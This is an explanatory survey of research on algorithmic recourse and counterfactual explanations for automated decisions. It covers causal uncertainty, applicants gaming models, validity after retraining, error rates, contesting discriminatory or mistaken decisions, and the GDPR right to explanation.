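The main objection to this approach is that lenders rarely know the true causal model. Karimi and colleagues accept the objection but reply that it applies to anyone who recommends actions. A lender who ignores the effect of income on savings when giving advice is still making a causal assumption, that the effect is zero.

They are right, but one assumption can be riskier than the other. Suppose the applicant saves only 10% of any extra income. With an income of 62.5, she has savings of 16.25 and a score of 95, so the lender refuses her. The advice to earn 20 more would have worked however much of the extra income she saved. In the spending example, though, advice that ignores the side effect fails. A lender that knows only whether the side effects help or hurt can therefore tell whether ignoring them is safe or risky.

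More data would help to estimate the 0.3, but Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020) prove in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* that if an action affects other features, no amount or type of data can in general guarantee recourse without the true equations.

Plečko and colleagues give an example of two causal models that no such data can distinguish. Suppose the lender requires a credit score of at least 1, scores average 0, and taking a course raises the average to 1. Each person's score is the average plus a personal term. In one model, the course leaves that term unchanged, so someone who was 0.5 above the old average ends up 0.5 above the new one. In the other, the course reverses the term's sign, so she ends up 0.5 below the new average. The terms are symmetric around zero, so the scores of people who took the course form the same bell curve in both models.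 Even a randomized trial could not distinguish the models, because it compares different people. Yet a person with a score of 0.5 would rise to 1.5 in the first model, meeting the lender's requirement, and stay at 0.5 in the second.

A course that reverses people's luck is contrived, and most analysts would dismiss it based on their judgement about how the world works, not on the data. Every calculation above relies on the same kind of judgement, namely that the applicant's personal term would stay the same when her income changed.

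Because of its proof, the 2020 paper aims for actions that work with high probability. One method it proposes assumes that the background terms are additive and follow bell curves. It models each feature with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that keeps a range of curves compatible with the data rather than a single equation. An action qualifies if the average output it leads to exceeds the threshold by a margin that grows with the uncertainty.

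Their other method makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates the average effect of an action on people who match the applicant on every feature the action cannot influence. This loses some information about her, so the second applicant, who saves less than most, would get advice based on what people at her new income typically save.

They tested both methods on simulated loan data with seven features, where they knew the true equations and could check whether each action would work. For a linear classifier, advice based on ordinary linear regression worked for only 19% of people, and advice based on a more flexible single fit worked for 41%. The Gaussian process method worked for everyone, and two versions of the group-average method worked for 93% and 94%. The more reliable advice required more effort, with an average effort score of 18.0 for the Gaussian process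 and about 22 to 24 for the group averages, compared with 15.8 for advice based on the true equations. The advantage was much smaller for a random forest, where advice based on linear regression already worked for 94%. Both methods need a correct causal graph and assume that no hidden factor influences several features at once.

### When nobody knows which way the cause runs

Even the graph may be uncertain. Savings might affect income, for example if people with savings can afford to wait for a better job. The two would be correlated either way. If savings affect income and not the reverse, the applicant who earns 12.5 more still has savings of 15, and her score is only 92.5.

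In *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026) look for actions that work under several causal graphs. In their mortgage example, the data fit both a graph in which savings reduce debt and one in which debt prevents saving. The easiest action under each graph fails under the other, but an action that sets both savings and debt works under either one and takes only slightly more effort. In the loan case, saving 10 more works whichever direction the causation runs.

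Li and colleagues start with all the graphs that imply the same pattern of statistical independence between features, then fit a Gaussian process model to each. Their stricter method accepts an action only if it passes under every graph. With many graphs, there may be no such action, so a second method accepts actions that pass under a chosen share of them, such as 80%.

In the largest test, which had 20 features linked in a chain and 20 possible graphs, the relaxed method gave advice to more people than the strict method but helped fewer. Of 1,000 simulated people, the strict method advised 341, and the advice worked for 251. The relaxed method advised 436, and the advice worked for 184. All 436 recommendations had passed a fresh check by the relaxed method. But that method only requires an action to work under 80% of the graphs, so the action can fail under four of the 20, and the true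 graph can be one of those four.

Relaxing the requirement helped in a simulated loan study where applicants could not raise their savings directly. With eight candidate graphs, the strict method found advice for only 19 of 1,000 people. Requiring success under half of the graphs raised this to 202, and more people succeeded. When applicants could raise their savings directly, the strict method found advice for about 92% of applicants, and almost all of it worked. The range of available actions therefore mattered more here than the number of graphs. Li and colleagues recommend telling people under which graphs an action fails, which would at least let an applicant judge whether those graphs describe her situation.

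These results all come from simulations, since checking an action requires the true model. The true graph must also be among the candidates, which a hidden common cause could prevent. Other recent work makes stronger assumptions. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026), for instance, takes the whole causal model as given and leaves uncertainty about the graph to future work. Beretta describes a general trade-off in which more powerful causal tools need stronger assumptions and so apply to fewer situations. A graph is enough to estimate how an action affects a group, but predicting its effect on one person also requires the causal model's equations.

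### Between one application and the next

Causal effects take time, but the equations for income and savings leave out this delay. If the applicant reapplies the day after her income reaches 62.5, her savings are still 15 and her score is 92.5. Beretta proposes including these delays in the cost of an action, because they also affect which actions are feasible before a deadline.

A person's other circumstances may change while she waits. Plečko and colleagues use the example of a student who skipped the teaching assistants' office hours and failed an exam. If everything else about her stayed the same, attending would raise her score from 0 to exactly 1, the pass mark. But her score also depends on her ability, stress and sleep. In the example, her ability stays the same but her stress and sleep can differ the next time, so someone who knows only her first result should give her a 50% chance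 of passing if she attends.

Ordinary records can be enough to estimate such chances if the unobserved factors vary in the same way before and after people act. An analyst must still assume how closely a person's two results are related. Plečko and colleagues show how to test that assumption, or do without it if necessary, using paired records of the same people before and after they acted. Paired records are needed if the unobserved factors shift, for example because students are more stressed before a second attempt. A lender could collect them by following refused applicants who took its advice and applied again.

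## Whether the advice still holds once people follow it

Suppose the refused applicant saves 10 more and applies again. The current model would now give her the 100 points she needs for the loan. But the lender may have trained a new model in the meantime, and may refuse her based on its score. She also may not have become more likely to repay. Advice can succeed in one of these respects and fail in the others.

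König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022), in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, distinguish acceptance, where the model gives the output the person wants, from improvement, where the actual outcome the model is predicting gets better. In lending, improvement means the person becomes someone who will repay. The causal method of Karimi and colleagues accounts for how savings respond to income, but like the 2017 search, it checks only for acceptance.

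### A better score from the same borrower

More income and savings plausibly help a person repay, but other features are only signs that she will. Suppose the lender adds 20 points for anyone who paid every phone bill on time in the past year, because reliable people tend to pay both their bills and their loans. The payment record is an effect of reliability and predicts repayment well as long as people pay their own bills. The applicant has missed a few. If her sister starts paying them from the applicant's account, her score rises from 80 to 100 after a year and the lender approves the loan, even though she is no more reliable than before and has no more money.

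König and colleagues call this gaming the model. In their example, a hospital wants to admit only visitors who don't have Covid, and it predicts this from whether they are vaccinated and whether they have symptoms. In the simulated data, the trained model admits everyone without symptoms, vaccinated or not. Hiding symptoms with cough drops takes a fifth of the effort of getting vaccinated, so a method that looks for the easiest way to be admitted recommends cough drops. Everyone who takes them is admitted, although the drops don't cure the infection. The model was right about roughly 95% of these visitors when it rejected them, but it is right about only roughly 5% of them after they take the drops.

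The hospital could train a model that relies less on symptoms, but features that people can game are often highly predictive, so the model might become less accurate. König and colleagues instead change the advice, which they argue serves both lenders and applicants. When advice doesn't improve applicants, a lender that promises to honour it commits itself to wrong decisions. Without that promise, applicants work towards an approval they may no longer be able to get. They accept that gaming may be justified when the model's task is morally questionable.

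### Advice aimed at repayment

Improvement-focused recourse adds repayment to the structural causal model as a variable separate from the lender's prediction of it. The method then searches for the easiest action that gives the person at least a chosen probability of repaying, such as 95%. Changing an effect of repayment takes effort but cannot raise this probability, so the method recommends changing only the causes of repayment.

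To estimate the probability for one person, the method needs her background terms, which depend partly on whether she would repay without the action. Nobody has observed that, so the method infers the terms twice, once assuming she would repay and once assuming she would not. In each case it calculates whether she would repay after the action, then weights the two results by how likely each case is given her present features. If the lender knows only the causal graph, a second version instead uses average effects on similar people, as Karimi and colleagues did.

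An accurate model should approve people who have improved, and König and colleagues prove a lower limit on how often it will. Suppose the model approves anyone whose estimated chance of repaying is above 50%, and the people who take an action have a 95% chance on average. The people it refuses have at most a 50% chance and those it approves have at most 100%, so it must approve at least nine in ten for the average to reach 95%. In general, for a target probability γ and a threshold t, the share approved is at least (γ − t) / (1 − t).

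This proof requires a special model when advice is based on one person's background terms, because her old form can contain information about those terms that her new form lacks. In a simplified example, a person's skill equals her training plus possibly one point, and her test score equals her skill plus possibly another point, up to a maximum of 2. Someone with no training and a score of 2 must have gained a point at both steps. If she now takes one unit of training, her skill will be 2. Her new form will show training of 1 and a score of 2, but someone with a skill of 1 could have the same form. König and colleagues therefore propose judging returning applicants on both forms, although in their experiments the ordinary model accepted nearly as many.

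They compared the methods on four simulated datasets, with ten runs of 200 people each. Two were abstract, with three features. In one, all the features were causes of the outcome, and in the other, one feature was an effect. The third was for predicting whether a programmer had senior-level skill from education, experience and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The fourth imitated a real Covid screening model. The table gives the results for nearest counterfactuals and for individual improvement-focused advice with a target of 95%. Effort can be compared only within a dataset.

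| Dataset | Advice | Improved | Accepted by the original model | Accepted by a refitted model | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three causes | Nearest counterfactual | 41% | 100% | 60% | 3.08 |
| Three causes | Improvement-focused | 95% | 100% | 99% | 4.08 |
| Two causes, one effect | Nearest counterfactual | 17% | 98% | 67% | 2.28 |
| Two causes, one effect | Improvement-focused | 96% | 98% | 98% | 3.32 |
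| Programming skill | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 76% | 1.34 |
| Programming skill | Improvement-focused | 98% | 98% | 98% | 11.23 |
| Covid screening | Nearest counterfactual | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.60 |
| Covid screening | Improvement-focused | 95% | 95% | 95% | 1.97 |

On the programming data, the methods that looked only for acceptance recommended that candidates work on their GitHub profiles, for example by adding more commits (recorded changes to code). Almost none of the candidates became qualified. The improvement-focused method recommended getting a degree or more experience, which took more than eight times the effort of the nearest counterfactual. The older kind of causal recourse took the least effort, at 0.11, about a hundredth of what the improvement-focused method required.

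When a model uses three causes of the outcome and none of its effects, people can't game it, yet fewer than half of those who followed the nearest counterfactual improved. This advice recommends only enough change to bring the model's estimate to 50%, so we should expect about half of the people who follow it to fail. These results assume that the causal model is correct, so they are a best case for the improvement-focused method.

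### Stopping exactly at the threshold

The refitted models in the table learned from the same data as the originals and were about as accurate, but they rejected between 0% and 40% of the people who had followed the nearest counterfactual. Two equally good models can put the line between approval and refusal in slightly different places, and the nearest counterfactual sits right on the first model's line. For the two abstract datasets, the refits also dropped the originals' penalty on large weights, which may explain part of the failure rate. On the Covid data, the counterfactual advice held for every refit, and the improvement-focused advice did slightly worse.

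Falling slightly short of the advice has the same effect as a small change in the model. If the lender tells the applicant to save 10 thousand more and she saves only 9.5 thousand, her score is 99 and the lender refuses her. If she were told to save 12 thousand more and did so, she would score 104. She would then still be approved if she fell 2 thousand short or if the threshold rose by 4 points, but not if both happened. The drawback is that she has to save an extra 2 thousand, which is unnecessary if nothing goes wrong.

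The margin should be wider the more the model is likely to change. Earlier work by Rawal and colleagues found that recommendations also stop working when a lender retrains on data from a later period or another region. A margin can allow for such changes if they are modest and have outside causes, but it is harder to set one for changes that the advice itself causes.

### When followers become training data

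A model can change the data it is later applied to, a problem known as performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on it and gives the example of a navigation system that predicts the fastest route. If enough drivers believe the prediction, they fill the road and the route is no longer the fastest. Similarly, a lender's customers may change their payment patterns in response to its model, and the correlations the model learned from earlier customers then stop holding. The survey counts recourse as a case of performative prediction too.

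In the hospital example, the hospital retrains its model after visitors have taken cough drops, using equal numbers of records from before and after. Having no symptoms is now a much weaker sign that a visitor is uninfected, and the new model refuses everyone who is unvaccinated. Cough drops still get a refused visitor admitted if the visitor was already vaccinated, but by the example's figures that is true of only about 13% of those refused.

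In *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025) work out when advice still holds after the model is retrained. They call a recourse method performatively valid if retraining never turns an approval into a refusal, whatever the mix of old records and records of people who followed the advice in the new training data. They assume that the retrained model is the best possible for its data and that there are no hidden common causes.

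König and colleagues compare two loan applicants with identical forms, one who always had these features and one who acquired them by following advice. If both are equally likely to repay, retraining the model gives the lender no reason to treat the form differently, and the advice stays valid. The advice can become invalid only if knowing that someone acted on it helps predict repayment beyond what her form shows. König and colleagues prove that this can happen only if the advice changes an effect of repayment, or if the loan refusal or the choice of advice depended on such an effect.

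Changing an effect is the simpler case. In their example, a patient in a closed psychiatric ward applies to spend a day outside. The model adds a general score, which reflects causes of the patient's safety that day, to the score from a quick mood test, which is an effect of that safety. Higher is safer on both, and the patient may go if the sum is at least zero. A patient with a general score of −1 therefore needs +1 on the test. Among patients who got these scores honestly, half are safe. Among those who got the +1 by changing their answers, the test result is uninformative, and only 16% are safe based on the general score alone. In any mixture of the two groups, fewer than half are safe, so the retrained model refuses them all. It also refuses every other patient whose scores sum to zero and whose general score is negative, including those who answered honestly.

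Even advice that changes only causes, the only kind improvement-focused recourse gives, can fail if an effect influenced who received it. Suppose an employer predicts whether applicants are qualified from whether they have a degree, which is a cause of being qualified, and whether they are active on GitHub, which is an effect. How well a person works alone also affects whether they are qualified, but the employer cannot see it. Everyone with a degree is active on GitHub, while applicants without one are active only if they are qualified. The employer rejects applicants who have no degree and are not active on GitHub, and advises them to get a degree.

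These people do not work well alone, or they would have been qualified and active without a degree. Among people who had a degree from the start, 55% are qualified, compared with only 18% of those who get one on this advice. Both groups now have a degree and an active profile, so the employer cannot tell them apart. If one in five people with such a profile got there by following the advice, about 48% of the combined group are qualified, and a model that requires 50% rejects all of them. The advice was sound for some of the people who took it, but others lost a job interview because of it.

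König and colleagues identify two conditions under which advice about causes remains valid. One is that the hidden influences are new each time, as when the patient's safety depends on the weather and on which questions the test contains. The earlier refusal then provides no information about the next occasion. Under the other condition, the hidden influences can stay the same, but the features must be as informative about them after the action as before. This holds if the effect is a weighted sum of the causes plus hidden terms, because subtracting the part due to the causes leaves the same hidden remainder whatever the person has changed, so the model can still take it into account. The condition fails in the GitHub example because getting a degree makes everyone active, so the profile no longer provides the information it used to.

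One sentence in the paper can be read as guaranteeing improvement-focused recourse without any such condition, but the degree example shows that a condition is needed. The only protection that needs neither condition is to keep effects out of both the model and the advice, which could make a lender's model much less accurate.

König and colleagues ran experiments in five artificial settings and one based on real students, where the model predicted college grades. Each setting had one cause and one effect. For each, they generated advice for thousands of rejected people, simulated the results, and retrained the model on data of which a third came from people who had followed the advice. With nearest counterfactuals, the share of followers whom the model accepted fell by 81 percentage points in the college setting, by 85 to 98 points in four of the artificial settings, and by only 1 point in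 the fifth. Individual causal recourse did about as badly, except that its smallest fall was 16 points. With improvement-focused advice, acceptance didn't change in any setting, including those that didn't meet the conditions of the proofs.

These falls are large partly because of the experiment's design. The researchers set the effort scores so that changing the effect was always easier, which ensured that the first two methods would recommend it. People who followed advice also made up a third of the training data, which is a large share. The results show how badly such advice can fail, but they don't measure how often it fails with an actual lender.

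One round of retraining doesn't settle whether the advice holds, because people respond to the new model too. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe a possible end point called a performatively stable model, which remains the best model for the data that its own use produces. Repeated retraining reaches one if losses and responses vary smoothly enough. König and colleagues point out that advice based on a stable model is performatively valid, but this is little help to applicants who acted on advice from an earlier model.

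### More approvals and more mistakes

Advice can also make decisions less accurate across a whole population before any retraining. *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* (Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven, 2023) measures accuracy by the expected share of wrong decisions, counting approval of someone who defaults and refusal of someone who would have repaid equally. By this measure, the best possible model refuses anyone with less than a 50% chance of repaying.

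Suppose a lender refuses an applicant who has a 10% chance of repaying, so the refusal has a 10% chance of being a mistake. She then follows advice that takes her exactly to the threshold, and the lender approves her. If her chance of repaying has really risen to that of other people at the threshold, it is 50%, and so is the chance that the approval is a mistake. If she has changed her features but not her chance of repaying, the approval has a 90% chance of being a mistake. Either way, a mistake has become more likely. Fokkema and colleagues prove that the expected number of mistakes rises across the whole population whenever the model is the best possible one, the advice takes people only as far as the threshold, and at least some refused people follow it.

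In one of their examples, people who will repay and people who won't form two equally large groups, shown as overlapping bell-shaped clouds. The best model is wrong about 12% of the time and refuses half of the population. Suppose everyone it refuses moves to the approval threshold. If their odds of repaying rise to match, to 50%, then half of them still won't repay. They make up 25% of the population, and adding the 6% who were wrongly approved from the start gives an error rate of 31%. If their odds of repaying don't change, the error rate is 50%.

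Real models are not the best possible, so Fokkema and colleagues also give conditions for imperfect ones. When people's odds don't change, advice increases the error rate exactly when at least half of the refused people who follow it would have defaulted. When their odds do change, advice increases the error rate if this share exceeds half by a margin that depends on how far the true odds at the model's threshold are from 50%. A reasonably accurate model will usually meet these conditions, but a poor one may not, and then advice can correct some of its mistakes.

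In the experiments, the advice raised the error rate of some models and lowered that of others. On US census data, advice from the 2017 search raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 21% to 30%, and that of naive Bayes, another simple classifier, from 18% to 76%. But it lowered the error rate of a set of boosted decision trees from 15% to 5%. On artificial data made of two nested circles, a logistic regression can only draw a straight line through both, and its error rate fell from 52% to 36%. The researchers could not observe whether people in the census data would really have changed, so they used a second model to estimate it. All these experiments assumed that people's odds changed along with their features, which is the more favourable assumption.

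Fokkema and colleagues conclude that recourse is unsuitable for broad adoption unless it is beneficial nearly all the time, which goes further than their results support. An applicant whose chance of repaying has risen from 10% to 50% is a better risk, but their measure counts only whether the lender decides correctly about her, which has become less likely. Their proof also depends on advice that moves applicants only as far as the acceptance threshold. If following advice had raised her chance to 95%, the lender would have been wrong about her one time in twenty instead of one in ten. They acknowledge that advice must take account of the chance of repaying to avoid their result, and point out that methods aimed at plausible or robust counterfactuals generally don't. Their case against advice that seeks only acceptance is strong, but it doesn't apply to advice that aims to improve the chance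 of repaying and leaves a margin above the threshold.

A lender that expects people to follow its advice can also change its model beforehand. Suppose every refused applicant within 20 points of the threshold will do what it takes to reach it. A lender that wants to lend only to people who start with at least 100 points can set the threshold at 120. Those who start between 100 and 120 will raise their scores to 120, and those below 100 will be too far away to try. The applicant with 80 points, who could have qualified by saving 10 more, now needs to save 20 more.

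The lender approves the same people it would have approved if it had kept the threshold at 100 and given no advice. If following the advice doesn't change applicants' odds of repaying, the error rate is also the same, and some of them have worked for a loan they would have got anyway. If it makes them more likely to repay, fewer default and the error rate falls. This is the one general case in which Fokkema and colleagues find that recourse reduces errors, and the benefit comes from applicants whom the lender would have approved without the advice.

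### Whether people act on the advice

None of these experiments involved real applicants, so the results depend on the researchers' assumptions about who would follow the advice. When Fokkema and colleagues gave everyone in their artificial data the same chance of acting, the change in the error rate was proportional to that chance. They also tried making people less likely to act the more they had to change, which seems more realistic. Fewer people would then follow improvement-focused advice, because it requires more effort.

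Studies with human participants cover how people experience advice more than what happens to them afterwards. Budde and colleagues cite psychological and interview studies which suggest that letting people rank the changes they would prefer takes them little effort and increases their satisfaction and trust. But people can be satisfied with advice that they never follow, or that will no longer work when the model is replaced. Budde and colleagues also repeat Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's concern that the people who most often need recourse may have the least time, energy and money to pursue it. If so, they will find it hardest to make the extra effort that more reliable advice requires. To find out what happens to people after they receive advice, a lender would have to record who acted on it, how much time, energy and money that took, whether the lender approved them the next time, and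 whether they repaid.

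## Getting advice and contesting an error

Advice on how to get the loan next time assumes that the lender was right to refuse it this time. If the refusal was a mistake, the lender should correct it without requiring the applicant to earn or save more. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes between using an explanation for recourse, to change a future decision, and for contestation, to change a past one.

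Someone who asks for advice trusts that the model works properly and that the advice describes it faithfully, while someone who contests a decision suspects an error. The lender may not want her to find an error, because the lender could lose its customers' trust or become liable.

Wachter and colleagues expected counterfactuals to help people contest decisions as well as to advise them. Huang and Grote ask whether, for several kinds of error that can lead to a refusal, a counterfactual would give a layperson enough evidence to have the decision reviewed. This requires showing a serious possibility of error, and getting the decision overturned may require more. They also assume that the model decides alone. If a loan officer has the final say, the applicant would also need to know how the officer interpreted the model's output.

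### Different changes for different purposes

Advice has to name something the applicant can change, but a discrimination claim usually depends on something she can't, such as her race, sex or age. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, an employer's model rejects a job candidate, Kenji. The smallest change that would have got him hired is one more year of experience, but the model would also have hired him if he had been white. The counterfactual about experience helps him plan his next application but gives him no grounds for complaint. The one about race is useless as advice, but it gives him a good reason to demand a review.

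Changing Kenji's race is not the smallest change that would alter the output, so a tool that reports only the smallest one would never mention race. Huang and Grote argue that he should still be able to rely on it, because there is no neutral way to measure which change is smallest. The relevant questions are whether the employer may lawfully or fairly use the feature and whether the output really depends on it.

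The methods that improve advice make faults harder to find. A search limited to changes a person can act on holds race and age fixed, so it cannot reveal that either one affected the decision. Wachter and colleagues discovered their law-school network's dependence on race only because they let the search change race.

### Discrimination

Huang and Grote take the case of Kyle Behm from the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh. Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skill service jobs with employers that screened candidates by personality test, and he did badly on the tests. It is hard to see how he has a valid complaint unless a better test result would have got him an interview. Even if this counterfactual is true, he has to show that his illness caused the poor result and has little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from earlier jobs to support the second point. Another candidate with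 the same test result, for whom the counterfactual is also true, might have no such reports, or might have done worse at work because of an illness.

The statement "If you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" needs much less support, so a counterfactual can expose discrimination. But someone has to check the right counterfactual, and checking one feature at a time is not enough.

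Suppose a second lender uses the familiar rule, income plus twice savings, but its model also adds 10 points for white applicants and 10 for men. A black woman with an income of 50 and savings of 15 scores 80. Changing only her race or only her sex would raise her score to 90, and the lender would still refuse her. Changing both would raise it to 100, and she would get the loan. Huang and Grote describe the same pattern for a job interview, and argue that the combined counterfactual is grounds for revoking the decision even though each single one is false. Two separate bonuses and a threshold produce this result without any special rule about black women.

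Ruling out discrimination therefore means checking every combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly, as it does with the flipsets of Ustun and colleagues. If n suspect features have two possible values each, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations to check, or 1,023 for ten features. Features with more values add more. Six ethnic groups, two sexes and five age bands give 6 × 2 × 5 = 60 possible profiles, so there are 59 to check besides the applicant's own.

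Checking only the profile that the model seems likely to favour, here a white man, can miss discrimination. This check works if every bonus favours the group the applicant suspects. But suppose the model adds 20 points for white applicants and subtracts 10 for men. A white man would then score 80 + 20 − 10 = 90 and be refused, while a white woman would score 100 and get the loan. Checking only the white man would miss this racial discrimination.

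Huang and Grote regard the growing number of combinations as a serious problem. It may not be one for the lender, because each check takes a single run of the model with the other features unchanged and requires no search. The lender could run all 59 checks at once and report any that change the decision. The number of combinations matters more to an applicant who has to choose a few checks herself.

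Such checks will not help if the model has no feature for race but uses a proxy for it, such as ZIP code in a segregated city. The applicant can ask what would have happened with a different ZIP code, but she has to argue, as Behm did, about what the feature represents. Even a successful check proves something only about her own case. It suggests that other people may have been treated the same way, but showing that a group was requires statistics on the whole group. Conversely, a model that performs equally well for every group can still have treated one person differently because of her race.

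### A pattern that does not fit the person

A model can rely on acceptable features and be accurate in general, yet still be wrong about a particular person. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts the risk of chronic fatigue from lifestyle and basic health history. It rates a vegan called Yaojun as high-risk and would not have done so if he ate meat. The pattern is reasonable for most people, because vegan diets tend to contain less iron and a lack of iron can cause anaemia and fatigue. But Yaojun has thalassemia, an inherited blood disorder, and patients like him tend to have too much iron, so the usual reason for expecting fatigue in vegans doesn't apply to him.

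If the model is right 95% of the time, Yaojun has to argue that his case is in the other 5%. The counterfactual about his diet helps because it shows which pattern the model relied on, but he would learn nothing useful from an equally true one about how much he sleeps. The hospital could choose the right counterfactual in advance only if it knew where its model goes wrong, and then it could presumably have fixed the model. Unlike developers, a patient can't look for bad patterns in the training data.

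Yaojun also needs to know how diet, iron, anaemia and thalassemia are connected. Even then, his argument doesn't prove the prediction wrong, because thalassemia can itself cause anaemia, so his risk of fatigue may be high for a different reason. He has shown that the model's basis for the prediction doesn't apply to him, which is a good reason for a doctor to review it.

### Errors in the record or the calculation

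In a third case, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its system lists her debt-to-income ratio as too high. The figure is wrong, perhaps because of a clerical error, an out-of-date record or a faulty formula. If the bank told her the ratio below which it would have approved her, she could see that hers was already lower. But errors like this are more or less random, so the counterfactual she receives isn't guaranteed to mention the feature that is wrong.

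A counterfactual can easily miss the error, as the loan rule shows. An applicant with an income of 70 and savings of 15 should score 100, but a clerk enters her savings as 5, so she scores 80. The explanation "With savings of 15, you would have got the loan" reveals the mistake at once, because she already has savings of 15. "With an income of 90, you would have got the loan" is just as true of the record the lender used, but it leads her to look for a better-paid job instead of correcting the record.

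Huang and Grote recommend showing people their records and asking them to confirm the details, which is simpler and will catch any wrong entry that they recognize, but not every error in the calculation. Suppose the clerk enters everything correctly, but a programming error makes the system count her savings once instead of twice. She scores 85 and the lender refuses her. A counterfactual stating that an income of 85 would have been enough would be true, and only someone who knows that savings should count twice could see the error.

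A decision can also be wrong because the model predicts the wrong thing. Huang and Grote mention a health system that used patients' costs to represent their medical needs, although the two can differ. A patient's counterfactual would correctly describe what would have changed her predicted costs, without revealing that costs were the wrong target. Huang and Grote treat this as an objection to using the model at all, which the institution has to answer for everyone it affects. It is sensible to separate this objection from errors in individual cases, but a person can then lose out because the target was badly chosen and have no error in her own case to point to.

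### Letting people ask their own questions

Since many counterfactuals are true at once, a lender can choose which to disclose. The second lender could truthfully tell the black woman that she needed to save 10 more, and leave out her race and sex. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh, whose work Huang and Grote discuss, call this explanation hacking. They propose that decision-makers be required to give the explanation that best helps the person understand the reasons for the decision. Huang and Grote reply that this is not enough to let people contest decisions. Low savings may well be the main reason for the refusal, but the woman would still have grounds for complaint if a white man with the same savings would have got the loan.

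They propose instead that people should be able to test their own counterfactuals on the model. Behm could ask whether a different test result would have got him the job, and then whether a different race would have, rather than only being told that a PhD would have. Letting him choose the questions makes it harder for the employer to hide an unwelcome answer. He can also draw on what only he knows, such as his medical history and his record in earlier jobs.

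The number of questions has to be limited because enough answers let someone reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information from it. If a lender returned scores, the answers to three questions would reveal the whole loan rule. An applicant with no income or savings scores 0, one with an income of 1 and no savings scores 1, and one with no income and savings of 1 scores 2. Answers of "approved" or "refused" each reveal less, but the information accumulates. A limit protects the lender and the people in its data but disadvantages the applicant, who might use up five questions without trying the right combination of race, sex and age. Huang and Grote suggest that she could start with her most plausible suspicion or spread her questions over different kinds of feature.

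People contesting a decision may not know which facts about them affected it. Behm knew about his bipolar disorder but might not have realized that it mattered to the personality test. Huang and Grote compare this to a patient with unexplained headaches who knows his own habits but not which of them are relevant, whereas a good doctor would know what to ask. They therefore adopt Vredenburgh's suggestion of case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, who would help people choose questions and interpret the answers. Institutions could also publish which features matter most to the model on average.

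This would be expensive, and many people liked counterfactuals partly because they seemed cheap and easy to understand. It might also expose business secrets, and it would tell people more about how to game a model, which the well-off are usually best placed to do. Critics of the right to explanation prefer to assess a model's effects on society or have independent bodies certify it, much as regulators approve medicines. Grote co-wrote a proposal for certification. He and Huang object that such schemes, on their own, give individuals no role.

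Auditors and applicants can both look for errors. An auditor who can run every combination for thousands of applicants is much more likely to find discrimination than one applicant who can ask five questions. But the auditor will not know that the record of Aisha's debts is out of date or that Yaojun has thalassemia.

### Why recourse matters

Philosophers give two main grounds for the claim that people are owed recourse. According to Huang and Grote's summary, Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020) base this claim on people's need to plan their lives. People pursue goals over many years, and they can do so only if the institutions they depend on are regular, understandable and open to correction. A loan is usually a means to something else, such as a home or a business, so a refusal the applicant can't do anything about may block that goal too.

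*The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes recourse on this view as a "modally robust good". A person has recourse only if she could get unfavourable decisions reversed in a range of circumstances, so escaping one such decision is not enough. Advice that stops working when the lender retrains its model therefore does not give an applicant recourse, even if she happens to reapply before then.

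Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022; also summarized by Huang and Grote) start from the capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are really able to do and be. On this view, recourse matters because it gives a person more options that she could actually take. Earning 20 more is not a real option for someone who cares full-time for a parent. Advice should therefore offer several different routes, suited to the time and money the person has.

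The two grounds can favour different advice. Someone who wants to plan needs advice that will still hold next year, while someone who lacks options needs more routes that she can manage. A wide safety margin helps with planning but can make some routes too difficult to manage.

Critics of both object that recourse can be paternalistic. A lender that recommends a course of action also steers people's financial and educational choices, perhaps towards what it thinks is good for them. Offering several routes reduces this worry but doesn't remove it, because the lender still chooses which routes to offer. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* adds that recourse usually begins after someone has fixed the goal, such as credit or a job. Recourse can therefore help an applicant get a loan, but it doesn't help her decide whether she should want one.

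Sullivan and Kasirzadeh's more serious objection, as Huang and Grote report it, is that recourse puts the burden of change on the person even when the decision was wrong. The second lender could advise the black woman to save 10 more, and the advice would work. But she would be making up for 20 points that the model withheld because of her race and sex, and the advice would not remedy the lender's wrong decision.

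### What the law requires

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers both contesting decisions and explaining them. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and affect them legally or in a similarly significant way. Exceptions include decisions that are necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has consented. In these two cases, the organization must let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 itself does not require the organization to give reasons or advice.

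Article 15(1)(h) adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Legal scholars long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union decided that it is. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit was very good, and the company explained only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight.

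The case could fall under Article 22 even though the phone company had only used another firm's score. The Court had ruled in 2023 that a credit score counts as an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains in *how much information needs to be provided to data subjects*.

In the 2025 judgment, the Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough. Its main purpose is to enable her to contest the decision. The Court added that the Austrian court could find it sufficient to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

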